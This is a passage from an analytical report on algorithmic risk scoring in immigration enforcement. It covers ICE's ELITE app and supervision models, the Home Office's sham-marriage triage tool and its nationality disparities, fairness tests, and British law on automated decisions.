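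A model trained to predict missed check-ins would differ from one trained to predict disappearance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 closed cases, 150 people missed a check-in, but 70 of them reappeared within a week and another 20 had moved and never received the notice. Only 60 had really dropped out of contact. The base rate is therefore 15% for missed check-ins and 6% for disappearance. A model trained on missed check-ins would partly learn to identify people with unreliable phones or long journeys to the office, so officers would be wrong to read its score as a risk of flight.

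The label also depends on who enters it. BI Inc., a subsidiary of the private prison company GEO Group, runs SmartLINK under the supervision programme, so its systems probably log many of the events that become violations. An ICE officer presumably decides when to record that someone has absconded, but neither the inventory nor the reporting on Hysen's letter confirms this. If some offices wait a week before recording it and others wait three months, the model's scores can reflect office habits rather than differences between people.

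The count of violations may have the same problem as the lost signals in the British tagging tool. Someone with a GPS device has more ways to incur a violation than someone with occasional appointments, so strict supervision could itself raise the score. DHS has not published enough detail to show whether this happened.

Because ICE uses inactive cases, its model will also overstate the risk for people who have just joined the programme, unless the analysts correct for the cases that are still open. Suppose 1,000 people join in the same month. A year later, 100 have absconded, 300 have finished their cases and 600 are still waiting for the immigration court. The absconding rate is 25% among the 400 inactive cases, but only 10% so far among everyone who joined. A model fitted to the inactive cases might still rank new participants in a sensible order, but a high-risk band with a fixed probability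 cutoff would include too many of them. The inventory entry mentions no correction.

### ELITE and the address score

ICE officers use ELITE at an earlier stage, when they are choosing people or places to visit. According to an internal user guide described in 404 Media's January 2026 news report *‘ELITE’*, an officer opens a map of potential targets and filters it under headings such as "Criminality" and "Location". The officer can select people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to see everyone the app places inside it. A separate search accepts up to 50 people at once. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out.

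Each person on the map has a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address. The app also shows which agency or database supplied the address. Sources include the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications, as well as CLEAR, which is probably the Thomson Reuters commercial database of that name. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing the same guide, reports that officers can also export lists of targets.

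Another filter shows "special operations", groups that ICE's leadership has defined in advance and wants officers to pursue. This is similar to the filters that British managers apply in IPIC. A person chooses the group, and the software makes that choice easy to act on.

ELITE gives each address a confidence score from 0 to 100, based on where the address came from and how recent it is. Examples in the ELITE guide are 98.95 and 77.25. Analysts could produce such a score by fitting a model to past visits, or by awarding points for a reliable source and deducting some for each month that passes. 404 Media's account of the guide doesn't specify the method, so it would be premature to call this a learned score.

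An ICE deportation officer whom court records identify only as JB testified in December 2025 that the app's number was a probability, but warned against relying on it. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy* quotes him as saying that the app "could say 100 percent, and it's wrong". ICE could test the score by taking 1,000 addresses rated at about 77 and counting how often officers found that the person lived there. If the count were close to 770, the score would be calibrated at that level. For the test to work, officers would have to record failed visits as carefully as arrests.

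### Where someone lives and what they have done

The Hurricane Score predicted a person's conduct, whereas ELITE's address score concerns only where a person lives. Even a perfect address score is no evidence that the person has broken a rule. Suppose 70% of the people on a map can lawfully be deported and 90% of the addresses are correct, with no connection between the two. A visit then has a 63% chance of reaching a deportable person at their home address. If ICE improved its addresses until 99% were correct, the chance would rise only to about 69%, because 30% of the people on the map still could not lawfully be deported.

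In February 2026 Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, granted a preliminary injunction in a case about warrantless arrests. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, his opinion describes ELITE as plotting people with an "immigration nexus". Testimony established that this could mean only some earlier contact with immigration authorities, and could include people who came lawfully and later became citizens. The user guide tells officers to confirm that each target is removable before acting. This check would catch such cases if officers had time to do it.

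Selection by area makes that check harder to apply. JB testified that officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there. A denser area can contain more targets even when each address is less certain. A housing complex with 40 pins, each with a 30% chance of being right, would have 12 targets on average, while a single house with a 95% score would have about one. But officers at the complex don't know which residents are targets. If 400 people live there, a resident they stop at random has a 3% chance of being one.

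The Oregon case shows how officers got from the map to an arrest. In October 2025 a team waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn. The judge said ICE had chosen the town because many farm workers lived there. The Portland field office had sent the team on what it called intelligence, and one officer messaged colleagues that the site was "target rich". JB suggested that officers had used ELITE to generate leads for the operation. The team ran number plates, saw a man get into a white van and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list, but followed the van without confirming who was driving. They later broke a window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, who became the lead plaintiff. An agent in the case said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

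ELITE's influence is hard to separate from other factors in this account. Officers who wanted to find farm workers could have picked Woodburn without an app, and the number plates came from a separate search. The judge's findings are also preliminary. Still, people who used the tool testified under oath, and their testimony establishes that at least some officers used ELITE to choose places as well as to look up people.

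Many more officers now have ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*) that it comes on every deportation officer's phone. One who joined in the recent hiring surge said new officers could open it before their background checks were complete.

### DHS's description of ELITE

DHS describes a much smaller tool in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, its inventory entry for ELITE. According to DHS, the AI is a commercial language model that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are often badly formatted. Officers review the resulting leads, decide which they can act on and share them with other offices. DHS gives 7 June 2025 as the date the system became operational. The entry does not mention a map or a confidence score.

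DHS's description and the reporting may cover different parts of one product, though *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) treats them as conflicting. DHS was filling in an inventory of AI, so it may have left out the map and its filters, which need no AI. A language model could read an address off an old warrant and pass it to the app, which would then rate the address and mark it on the map. If so, DHS's description is accurate about the language model but of little use for understanding what the app does.

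DHS used this narrow description to conclude that ELITE's output is not a "principal basis" for important decisions and so needs no extra safeguards under federal AI policy. DHS also describes the outputs as "enriched leads" in one field of the entry and as "limited to normalized address data" in another. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because officers use a lead to decide whom to consider arresting, whereas a normalized address only helps them find someone they have already chosen.

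### ImmigrationOS and other contracts

Palantir is also building ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to cover immigration cases from start to finish. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues report that public descriptions of it include "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization" and tracking of people who leave on their own. An internal Palantir document that 404 Media obtained earlier refers to helping ICE "prioritize enforcement actions". This wording shows that ICE wanted software to help it choose cases, but not whether ImmigrationOS now ranks anyone or how.

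Jacobs, in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, writes that ImmigrationOS's algorithms rank leads for field officers, but gives no source. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes ELITE as the part of a larger Palantir system that officers use in the field. This is plausible because a $29.9 million contract addendum names ELITE along with other ICE tools. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues, however, consider the exact relationship unresolved. Sworn testimony describes officers using ELITE, but so far the only evidence of ranking in ImmigrationOS is contract language.

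A newer contract is closer in purpose to the retired Hurricane Score. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that in September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess the role of any AI the company used, so it is unclear whether the work will involve a learned score.

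### Summaries and categories for tips

Since 2 May 2025, ICE has used another Palantir product to process tips that the public sends through its website. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever the tip's original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. DHS says this helps staff deal more quickly with tips in urgent categories, so the category can affect which tips they handle first, even though the model doesn't score anyone.

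The summary also affects how an analyst first understands the tip. Suppose someone writes that a former business partner, who owes them money, "might be" employing people without papers. A summary that reads "restaurant employing unauthorised workers" leaves out the writer's uncertainty and possible motive. The analyst can still open the original, and can click a button to translate it if it is in another language, but has less reason to do so if the summary seems clear. A tip in the wrong category may also wait behind less serious ones. DHS rates the system as not high-impact, and its entry contains no figures on how often analysts change the category or find a mistake in the summary.

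## Fraud flags and the unequal investigation of nationalities

A fraud flag marks a file for investigation of possible deception, such as a forged document or a marriage solely for immigration purposes. The best-documented British example is a Home Office tool that assigns a "pass" or "fail" to couples who want to marry. Unlike IPIC, it is a trained model. It has failed couples of some nationalities about twice as often as couples of others, and the dispute about it is largely over what that difference means.

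### What a fraud flag measures

An authority wants its flag to track fraud, but it rarely knows for certain which old files were fraudulent, so analysts have to fit the model to something that officials recorded. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old marriage files involved shams, and officers suspected 100 couples, 30 of them correctly. A model fitted to those suspicions would learn what the 100 couples had in common, including whatever led officers to suspect 70 genuine couples and overlook 20 shams.

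The model may flag a couple whom no official has suspected. The flag means that they resemble couples whom officials suspected in the past, which falls short of evidence of fraud. Confirmed findings make better training data than suspicions, but they are still officials' judgements. Under the Home Office's staff guidance, *Marriage investigations* (2025), an officer needs only to think it more likely than not that a marriage is a sham, and the evidence usually consists of circumstantial signs that prove little individually.

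### How couples reach the tool

In British law, a marriage is a sham if the couple have no genuine relationship and at least one partner marries to get around immigration controls. Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office unless each partner is a British or Irish citizen, has status under the EU Settlement Scheme, or can prove an exemption, such as a fiancé visa. This referral requires no suspicion. A registrar who does suspect a sham must also file a section 24 report.

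Couples in England and Wales then go through the automated triage, while staff assess couples in Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand against the same risk factors.

According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination*, the Home Office first automated the process in March 2015, using rules. In April 2019 it introduced a new version that its analysts had developed by applying machine learning to three years of referrals. The department said the new version would leave less room for explicit discrimination.

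The model uses eight risk factors, three of which are public:

- the registrar's observations of unusual behaviour by the couple
- the number of trips the partners have taken together
- the difference between their ages, measured in days

The Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) quotes the department's equality assessment, which examines how a policy affects different groups. The department wrote there that the most powerful factors concerned the couple's interactions. It also wrote that the model combines all eight factors, so a large age gap does not by itself produce a fail. The department has refused to disclose the other five factors (a later section covers this dispute).

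The first factor makes an official's suspicion an input to the model. The Home Office defends this by saying that registrars meet many couples and can recognise unusual behaviour. That's plausible, and the department could test it by counting how often past section 24 reports led to a finding that the marriage was a sham. But a registrar who finds certain religious or cultural customs odd will also report more couples who follow them, and the model will count those reports as signs of fraud.

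### From a fail to an interview

A couple who pass can marry after the normal 28-day notice period. If they fail, the Home Office can extend the period to 70 days and investigate. Under its 2021 guidance, the period "will be extended" after a fail. Under the November 2025 version, it "may be extended" after "additional scrutiny from a decision maker". The new wording has an officer review the case between the flag and the investigation, but does not specify what that officer must check.

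An investigating officer then invites the partners to an interview and, where possible, questions each of them alone. The officer may ask about their families, living arrangements and plans, and may require documents or photographs. If either partner fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, the couple cannot marry on that notice and must start again. If both comply, they can marry even if the officer decides that the relationship is a sham. However, a partner can still lose their permission to stay and be removed because of that finding.

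The questioning can also burden genuine couples. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice cites reports from 2019 of officials asking couples about their sex lives and passing around their intimate photographs. Current guidance tells officers to avoid such questions. It also forbids unannounced visits to test a relationship under this scheme, although officers can still visit as part of a separate investigation of suspected immigration offences.

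openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* reports that between 2016 and 2022 registrars referred 107,432 cases, of which officials investigated about 15,000 and found 1,319 to be shams. That is about 9% of investigations, a more informative figure than the 1.2% of referrals the article emphasises, because registrars had to refer most of these couples whether or not they suspected anything. The 9% is still not the model's precision, because the figures include three years before the 2019 version of the model, and an officer can close a case because a couple failed to comply, without deciding whether the relationship was genuine.

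The Home Office also deported 2,211 people after referrals in this period. openDemocracy infers that many of them had committed other immigration offences, because there were more deportations than sham cases. The comparison is loose because one case involves two people, but the inference is reasonable. A man in a genuine relationship can face removal if an investigation into his marriage reveals that his visa has expired. If the department counted his removal as a success for the tool, it would be crediting a fraud flag with finding an overstayer.

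### Fail rates by nationality

The equality assessment included a graph of fail rates, with only some nationalities labelled. Joe Tomlinson, a professor of public law, read approximate values from the graph for *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a First-tier Tribunal case about access to the department's documents.

| Nationality of at least one partner | Couples assessed | Share who failed |
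|---|---|---|
| Albanian | More than about 1,250 | 20–25% |
| Romanian | More than about 1,250 | 20–25% |
| Bulgarian | Fewer than 500 | 20–25% |
| Greek | Fewer than 500 | 20–25% |
| Pakistani | More than about 1,250 | About 15% |
| Indian | More than about 1,250 | About 10% |

Chance doesn't explain the gap between the larger groups. In a group of 1,250 couples, random variation would rarely move the rate by more than about two percentage points. If exactly 1,250 couples included a Romanian and 20% failed, the tool failed 250 of them, compared with the 125 it would have failed at the Indian rate of 10%.

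Tomlinson also compared the fail rates with each nationality's share of the migrant population, but conceded that the population data were not directly about marriages. This comparison is weaker because some groups marry more often than others, or more often marry someone whom the registrar must refer. The rates in the table avoid this problem because they count only couples who went through triage.

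Until July 2021, EU citizens counted as protected nationals, so the tool assessed Greek citizens only if they were marrying someone who was not protected. The Greek fail rate therefore covers only these mixed couples, and a Greek marrying an Albanian could count towards both nationalities. Under the free movement rules of the time, marrying an EU citizen could also give someone the right to live in Britain. This may have motivated some sham marriages and so explain part of the difference, but the fail rates cannot show whether it did.

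The overall investigation rate was lower than any of the labelled fail rates. *The Home Office Laboratory* reports 16,600 notifications of marriages involving a non-European national in twelve months across 2019 and 2020. The department investigated 1,299 of them, or about 8%. Officers may have cleared some couples who had failed, or couples of other nationalities may have failed much less often. The two sets of figures may also cover different periods.

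The pattern may have changed since. openDemocracy reports that the Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity, later found that couples with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those with a Bangladeshi partner, the next most likely group.

### How nationality can matter without being an input

The Home Office has denied that the model uses nationality as a factor, according to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. The Bureau reported that the equality assessment described nationality data as part of the triage process, though not decisive on its own. Tomlinson read the same assessment as excluding nationality from the criteria. These accounts would be consistent if the department used nationality only to establish which couples it had to assess.

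A tool's results can still depend on nationality after nationality is removed from its inputs. A *proxy* is a piece of information that partly reveals another, as a school's name can reveal a pupil's sex if the school admits only girls. Shared travel could be a proxy for nationality. Some genuine couples rarely fly together because one partner can't get a visa, can't leave Britain while an application is pending, or can't afford the tickets. If people of one nationality face these obstacles more often, they will take fewer trips with their partners.

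Suppose a simple tool flags every couple with no shared flights. Two nationalities have 1,000 couples each and the same number of shams, but 10% of genuine couples from nationality A have never flown together, compared with 24% from nationality B:

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shams | 50 | 50 |
| Shams flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Genuine couples flagged | 95 | 228 |
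| Share of couples flagged | 13.5% | 26.8% |
| Share of flagged couples who are shams | 30% | 15% |

The tool flags nationality B twice as often although fraud is equally common in both groups. Nationality is not one of its inputs, and a lack of shared flights is a sign of a sham in each group.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave evidence to the First-tier Tribunal about other ways in which the British model could produce such a gap. If investigators believed that certain nationalities or age gaps were suspicious, they might have examined those couples more rigorously and recorded more shams among them. A model trained on the results would learn the investigators' belief as if it were a fact about marriages. (A later section covers how a tool's own selections can then reinforce the pattern.)

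Binns also described a problem that could arise even if every old record were correct. A wide age gap might indicate a sham marriage in most of the population but be normal in genuine marriages within a small minority. A model fitted to everyone would mostly learn the majority's pattern and make more mistakes about the minority. The analysts could reduce those mistakes by giving the model each person's nationality or by building a separate model for the minority. Either change would mean treating people differently because of nationality, which the Home Office says it wanted to avoid.

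Sham marriages may simply have been more common among the couples who failed more often. Fail rates alone can't show whether the difference comes from that, a bad proxy or a biased record.

### The outcome test

In the outcome test, an analyst calculates the share of investigations opened after a flag that confirmed fraud in each group. If officials need less evidence to investigate one nationality than another, they will investigate more innocent people of that nationality, and a smaller share of those investigations should confirm fraud.

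In the example above, officers who investigated everyone flagged would confirm shams in 30% of cases from nationality A and 15% from nationality B. The difference would suggest that a flag is weaker evidence of fraud for nationality B. If both shares were 30%, nationality B's higher flag rate would be easier to defend, since the extra investigations would find fraud just as often.

To run this test on the British tool, an outsider would need the number of investigations and sham findings for each nationality. openDemocracy's total of 1,319 shams is not broken down by nationality.

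The test also assumes that investigators reach the right answer, so prejudice among them could make a biased tool look fair. Suppose they wrongly decided that 38 of the 228 genuine couples flagged from nationality B were shams. They would record 78 shams among 268 investigations, or 29%, and the gap would almost disappear.

Wrong findings are a practical concern when counting fraud cases. The law firm Duncan Lewis describes a client whom the Home Office detained after concluding that his proposed marriage was a sham. He submitted a year's worth of calls, messages and photographs, and the department agreed to reconsider after the High Court allowed his challenge to proceed. Neither decision established that the relationship was genuine, and the account comes from the client's own lawyers. But an analyst who had counted the original finding as a confirmed fraud would have had to revisit that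 classification.

### Why one fair threshold can give different results

Even with perfect investigations, the shares of confirmed fraud can differ between groups that a tool treats identically. Suppose a well-calibrated model flags every couple with at least a 20% chance of being a sham. It flags 200 couples from each of two nationalities, C and D, and each flagged couple has either a 25% or a 65% chance:

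| | Nationality C | Nationality D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged couples with a 25% chance | 100 | 180 |
| Flagged couples with a 65% chance | 100 | 20 |
| Expected shams | 90 | 58 |
| Share of investigations confirming a sham | 45% | 29% |

The model used one threshold, so two couples with the same chance of being a sham got the same result whatever their nationality. The outcome test would still suggest bias against nationality D, because the shares differ. They differ because more of nationality C's flagged couples were far above the threshold. Statisticians call this *infra-marginality*. Only borderline cases show where officials set the threshold, and the average investigation in a group can differ greatly from its borderline cases.

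The test can also miss bias. Suppose officials investigate couples of nationality C when the chance of a sham marriage is above 20%, but couples of nationality D when it is above 10%. All of the flagged couples from C have a 25% chance. Half of those from D have a 12% chance and half have a 38% chance. Investigators would confirm shams in 25% of cases in both groups, so the test would find no difference, although officials investigated couples from D on weaker suspicion.

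A better comparison looks only at couples just above the threshold. If the tool flags everyone above 20%, an analyst could take couples who scored between 20% and 25% and compare how often investigators confirmed a sham marriage in each nationality. The Home Office could do this if it kept the scores, but an outsider with only pass and fail results could not. A nationality with 400 couples might have only 15 in that band, so one or two extra findings would change its rate considerably.

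This comparison would not settle whether the scores were fair. In the shared-flights example, everyone flagged had the same value on the only factor, so a more carefully chosen threshold would not have helped nationality B. The analysts would have to add better evidence about each relationship. A large difference in outcomes is therefore a good reason to examine the risk factors, but it doesn't prove discrimination by itself.

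### What the Home Office has to justify

British equality law treats nationality as part of race. An authority can discriminate indirectly by applying the same criterion to everyone if that criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The difference is lawful if the authority shows that the criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The aim is easier to justify, since few people would deny that a government may try to detect sham marriages. Proportionality requires evidence that the criteria help find them, and a comparison with alternatives that would burden the group less. Suppose analysts replaced the shared-flights factor in the earlier example, and the new tool found 38 sham marriages instead of 40 in each nationality but flagged 120 genuine couples from nationality B instead of 228. To keep the original tool, the authority would have to explain why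 finding two more sham marriages in each nationality justified investigating another 108 genuine couples from nationality B.

The Home Office has published much less than such an argument would need. In the equality assessment, it acknowledged that some nationalities were more likely to fail and said that the relevant combinations of criteria occurred more often among them. This explains how the difference arises but does not show that the criteria identify shams equally well in each group. The department also wrote that the differences were not in themselves indirect discrimination but "a record of those nationalities involved", and later told the Bureau that the system was "not indirectly biased". Binns told the tribunal that he knew of no objective justification from the department.

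The Home Office did disclose the age-gap factor. In an email that the Upper Tribunal quotes, an official explained that it did so because the public had an interest in understanding how it justified possible indirect discrimination by age. The official said the remaining factors were different because they did not use protected characteristics. But a factor can disadvantage a nationality without referring to it, so the public arguably has the same interest in an explanation of those factors.

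In its 2023 ruling, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination" for the reasons PLP had given, and wrote that PLP had been able to "legally demonstrate" this without seeing the secret criteria. These remarks carry limited weight as evidence about the tool, because the panel was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information. The department was not a party to the case, and the panel did not examine whether it could justify the difference between nationalities.

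The tribunal also reasoned that the investigation, not the triage, determines what happens to a couple. This is largely right about their immigration status, but less convincing about the longer wait and the interview, which a couple may face because they failed triage, even if the officer later decides that their relationship is genuine.

Public Law Project (PLP) began a separate challenge to the tool itself on 16 February 2023, with a formal letter that precedes a claim for judicial review. It argued that the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly and that the Home Office had not met its duty to consider equality. It also raised concerns about transparency and about whether an official reviewed every fail. PLP maintained that only the tool's own results suggested that the affected nationalities entered more sham marriages. The department can't use a high fail rate to justify the criteria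 that produced it.

The Upper Tribunal dismissed PLP's information appeal in February 2024 without deciding whether the tool discriminates. No court is known to have ruled on the discrimination challenge. The November 2025 guidance still describes the triage process, and in May 2026 a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Sham Marriage* (Norris, 2026), that the wider referral and investigation scheme continues.

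### The visa-streaming tool and Asylum Text Analytics

The Home Office had already withdrawn a visa-streaming tool that used nationality openly. The tool rated applications green, amber or red, and counted a "suspect nationality" towards a red rating. Public Law Project's *Written evidence*, which the charity submitted to Parliament in 2021, reports that officials examined red-rated applications more closely and more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them more often. A higher refusal rate could therefore have been partly due to the rating itself, not just the applications.

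The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a campaign group, challenged the tool as racially discriminatory. In response, the Home Office suspended it in August 2020 and promised a review, but the challenge did not produce a judgment on when an authority may use nationality to sort applications. It is also unclear from accounts of the withdrawal what the department used to sort visa applications afterwards.

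US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles immigration applications, used a programme called Asylum Text Analytics to look for fraud in asylum claims. The programme compared applicants' written accounts and picked out shared wording, which may indicate that people copied or bought a story. It reportedly ended in 2024.

Shared wording also has innocent causes. If 60 people flee the same town after a raid and use the same interpreter, their accounts may contain nearly identical sentences. A language with few interpreters would produce more of these matches, so the matches could become a proxy for nationality. An officer would need to find out who wrote the accounts before treating a match as evidence of fraud.

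The programme has no clear successor. ICE's 2026 contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services also covers possible fraud, but ICE is a different agency and the contract concerns monitoring people, so it is not evidence that anyone has resumed comparing asylum accounts.

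## When a recommendation counts as a decision

A couple who fail the Home Office's marriage triage may have to wait longer to marry, whatever an officer later concludes about them. Authorities usually say that such tools only set the order of work and that a person always decides. Critics argue that some outputs are *de facto decisions*, meaning that they settle what happens even though an official formally decides. The dispute matters legally because some data protection safeguards apply only when a machine makes the decision alone, or nearly alone.

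Step by step, the critics' argument is:

1. Being investigated has serious effects, whatever the investigation finds.
2. When officers can investigate only a few files, the tool largely fixes which ones.
3. Officers seldom have the information, the time or the incentive to reject what the tool suggests.
4. So the tool's output is, in practice, the decision to investigate.

### The effects of an investigation

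Investigations can do harm. Genuine couples have had to answer questions about their private lives, and the officers in Woodburn broke a van window before confirming who was inside.

The claim is much weaker if "investigation" only means that an officer reads a file. If the officer closes the file after four minutes, the person has lost nothing and will probably never hear about it, so the authorities can fairly say that bringing a file to an officer's attention does no harm by itself.

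Whether a recommendation counts as a decision depends on the step that follows it. If a tool's output leads straight to an interview, a referral or a visit, it burdens the person before anyone has found anything wrong. If an officer first reads the whole file and is free to close it, the tool has only determined which file the officer reads.

### How far the tool fixes who is investigated

The tool's influence depends on how often officers investigate the people it recommends and how often they investigate everyone else. Suppose officers investigate 900 of the 1,000 people a tool recommends and 45 of the 9,000 it doesn't. A recommendation raises a person's chance of investigation from 0.5% to 90%. If tip-offs led officers to investigate 900 of the 9,000 instead of 45, half of all investigations would come from tip-offs rather than the tool.

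People decide which kinds of case an authority pursues, because officials write the rules and managers set the filters. Authorities can therefore argue that people make the selection. But the official who wrote a rule two years ago has never heard of the man it selects today. If nobody looks at his circumstances before an officer calls him in, the software has selected him by applying the policy.

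Officers can usually reject a file the tool selects, but they often can't add one it leaves out. When they can't, the tool's output is final, however diligent and sceptical the officers are. The argument that a recommendation counts as a decision therefore depends on officers deferring to the tool only for the people it selects.

This asymmetry helps the authorities more than it first appears to, because the tool has most control over the people it leaves out, and being left out of an enforcement queue is usually good for them. Exceptions include people who want help to return home and people waiting for officials to review a restriction. For most people, the harmful outcome is selection, which an officer can still prevent.

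### Whether officers can reject the output

To reject a recommendation, an officer needs access to the facts the tool lacked, time to read them, and no penalty for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, the review may be a formality. For example, an officer with half an hour per file but no access to the medical records will still approve an interview with someone too ill to attend.

Neither the Home Office's encouragement to reject unsuitable recommendations nor the extra work that rejecting takes establishes how often officers correct mistakes. The acceptance rate doesn't either. Suppose an independent reviewer reads 1,000 recommendations in each of three offices and decides which ones were wrong:

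| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones officers rejected | Share of all recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 150 | 15 | 98.5% |
| Office B | 150 | 140 | 86% |
| Office C | 10 | 9 | 99.1% |

In this example, officers never reject a correct recommendation. Officers in offices A and C both accept almost every recommendation, but those in C catch nine in ten of the tool's mistakes and those in A catch only one in ten, so the tool's output has become the decision only in office A.

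### Which decision is in dispute

If all three claims hold for a tool, its output is the decision to investigate, though not necessarily a decision to remove anyone. When critics say that a tool decides who is investigated, the authorities often reply that it does not decide who is removed. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or refuse bail. This may well be correct, but it leaves open who decided that a particular person should come in for an interview.

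A careful later decision can prevent a wrongful removal, but it can't undo earlier effects, such as the extra weeks the couple have already waited. The official making that decision may also know that a tool picked the case, and may take that as a sign that something is wrong with the case.

### Four cases

If officers read 50 files a week from a queue of 1,000 until they have read them all, the ranking determines only whether they read a file in week 1 or week 20. Such a ranking is hardly a decision about anyone unless waiting does harm, as it would for someone who must wear an ankle tag until the review. Officers must also actually get through every file. If 60 new files arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten a week, and officers may never reach a file near the bottom.

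If officers read only the top 1,000 of 10,000 files, the ranking determines which 9,000 go unread. Managers chose the cutoff, but nobody compared the 1,000th file with the 1,001st, and the two may be almost identical. For people in the top 1,000, the ranking is a de facto decision that an officer will read their files. It becomes a de facto decision to investigate them only if officers approve nearly every case without considering it properly.

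The British tagging tool is a stronger case because it could not recommend an end to tracking. Giving reviewers more time would not add that option. Unless officials considered ending the tracking in a separate process, the tool's recommendation was in effect a decision to continue it.

A map that sends officers to an area, as ELITE has done, fits the concept least well. In the earlier example of a housing complex with 400 residents and 12 real targets, if officers stop 20 residents at random, on average about 19 will not be targets. The officers, not the map, select those people, but without the map they would be somewhere else. The map's output is close to a decision about the place, and it greatly raises each resident's chance of being stopped.

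### The British test before and after February 2026

Until 4 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could make such a decision only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented.

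Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D. Parts of the section took effect for limited purposes on 19 June 2025, and the rest on 5 February 2026. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*, the old safeguards still govern earlier decisions, so a challenge to a tagging review from 2023 would rely on the old law.

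Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour.

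An authority that makes a significant decision by solely automated means must tell the person about it and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for special categories of data, such as health data. Without explicit consent, an authority may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only under narrow conditions, including a substantial public interest. IPIC's inputs include health information, so these limits could apply if a court found that officers' review of its output was not meaningful.

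The Act does not define "meaningful". A sensible working definition is review by a person who has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. The same section of the Act supports a demanding reading, because it sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". IPIC's accept and reject buttons would easily pass that test. Because Parliament chose different words for other public bodies, a court would probably require more from the Home Office than giving officials the option to accept or reject.

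With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a specified kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to declare whether an officer's acceptance of a recommendation counts as meaningful involvement.

### The regulator's draft guidance

The ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May on draft guidance about the new articles. Under its chapter *What is ADM*, an organisation must establish whether its system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The chapter explains that a system can count as ADM without using artificial intelligence or complex algorithms. A tool such as IPIC is therefore not exempt merely because it uses written rules instead of a trained model.

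The proposed meaning of "decision" is broad. According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it includes a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken", so a recommendation to interview someone would seem to qualify. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices", which could plausibly cover a long delay to a wedding but not a quick look at a file.

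What counts as human involvement therefore matters most, and ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls tools that rank candidates a "textbook example".

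A job applicant ranked near the bottom of a list loses the chance of a job without anyone reading the application, whereas a person ranked near the bottom of an immigration enforcement list is usually better off. The recruitment finding therefore supports the general idea that a ranking can be a decision, but it applies directly only to immigration queues in which low-ranked people miss something they want.

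EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the draft covers an "extremely narrow area" because it excludes every consequential decision that has any meaningful human involvement. If a faulty rule flags someone and an officer then reviews the case properly, that person gets none of the special safeguards. Other data protection duties still apply, so the gap is smaller than the criticism may suggest. The regulator must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* expected to appear later in 2026.

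### Which British regime covers immigration enforcement

The UK GDPR covers ordinary administration, which includes most work on returns. Detaining or removing someone who has no permission to stay is an administrative measure, even if it can feel like a punishment. Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* applies instead when the Home Office processes data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A case can come under both regimes at different stages, for example if officials arranging a man's departure find evidence that he has been forging passports for others.

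Part 3 has almost the same test for human involvement, but it covers only adverse effects. It also lets an authority withhold the usual safeguards for listed reasons, such as avoiding obstruction of an official investigation. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Withholding the safeguards makes sense if telling a suspected smuggler about his selection would let him destroy evidence, but a person selected by mistake may also learn about it only after officers have acted. Article 22C has no matching exception, so the choice of regime can affect when someone can object.

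### Privacy International's claim about IPIC

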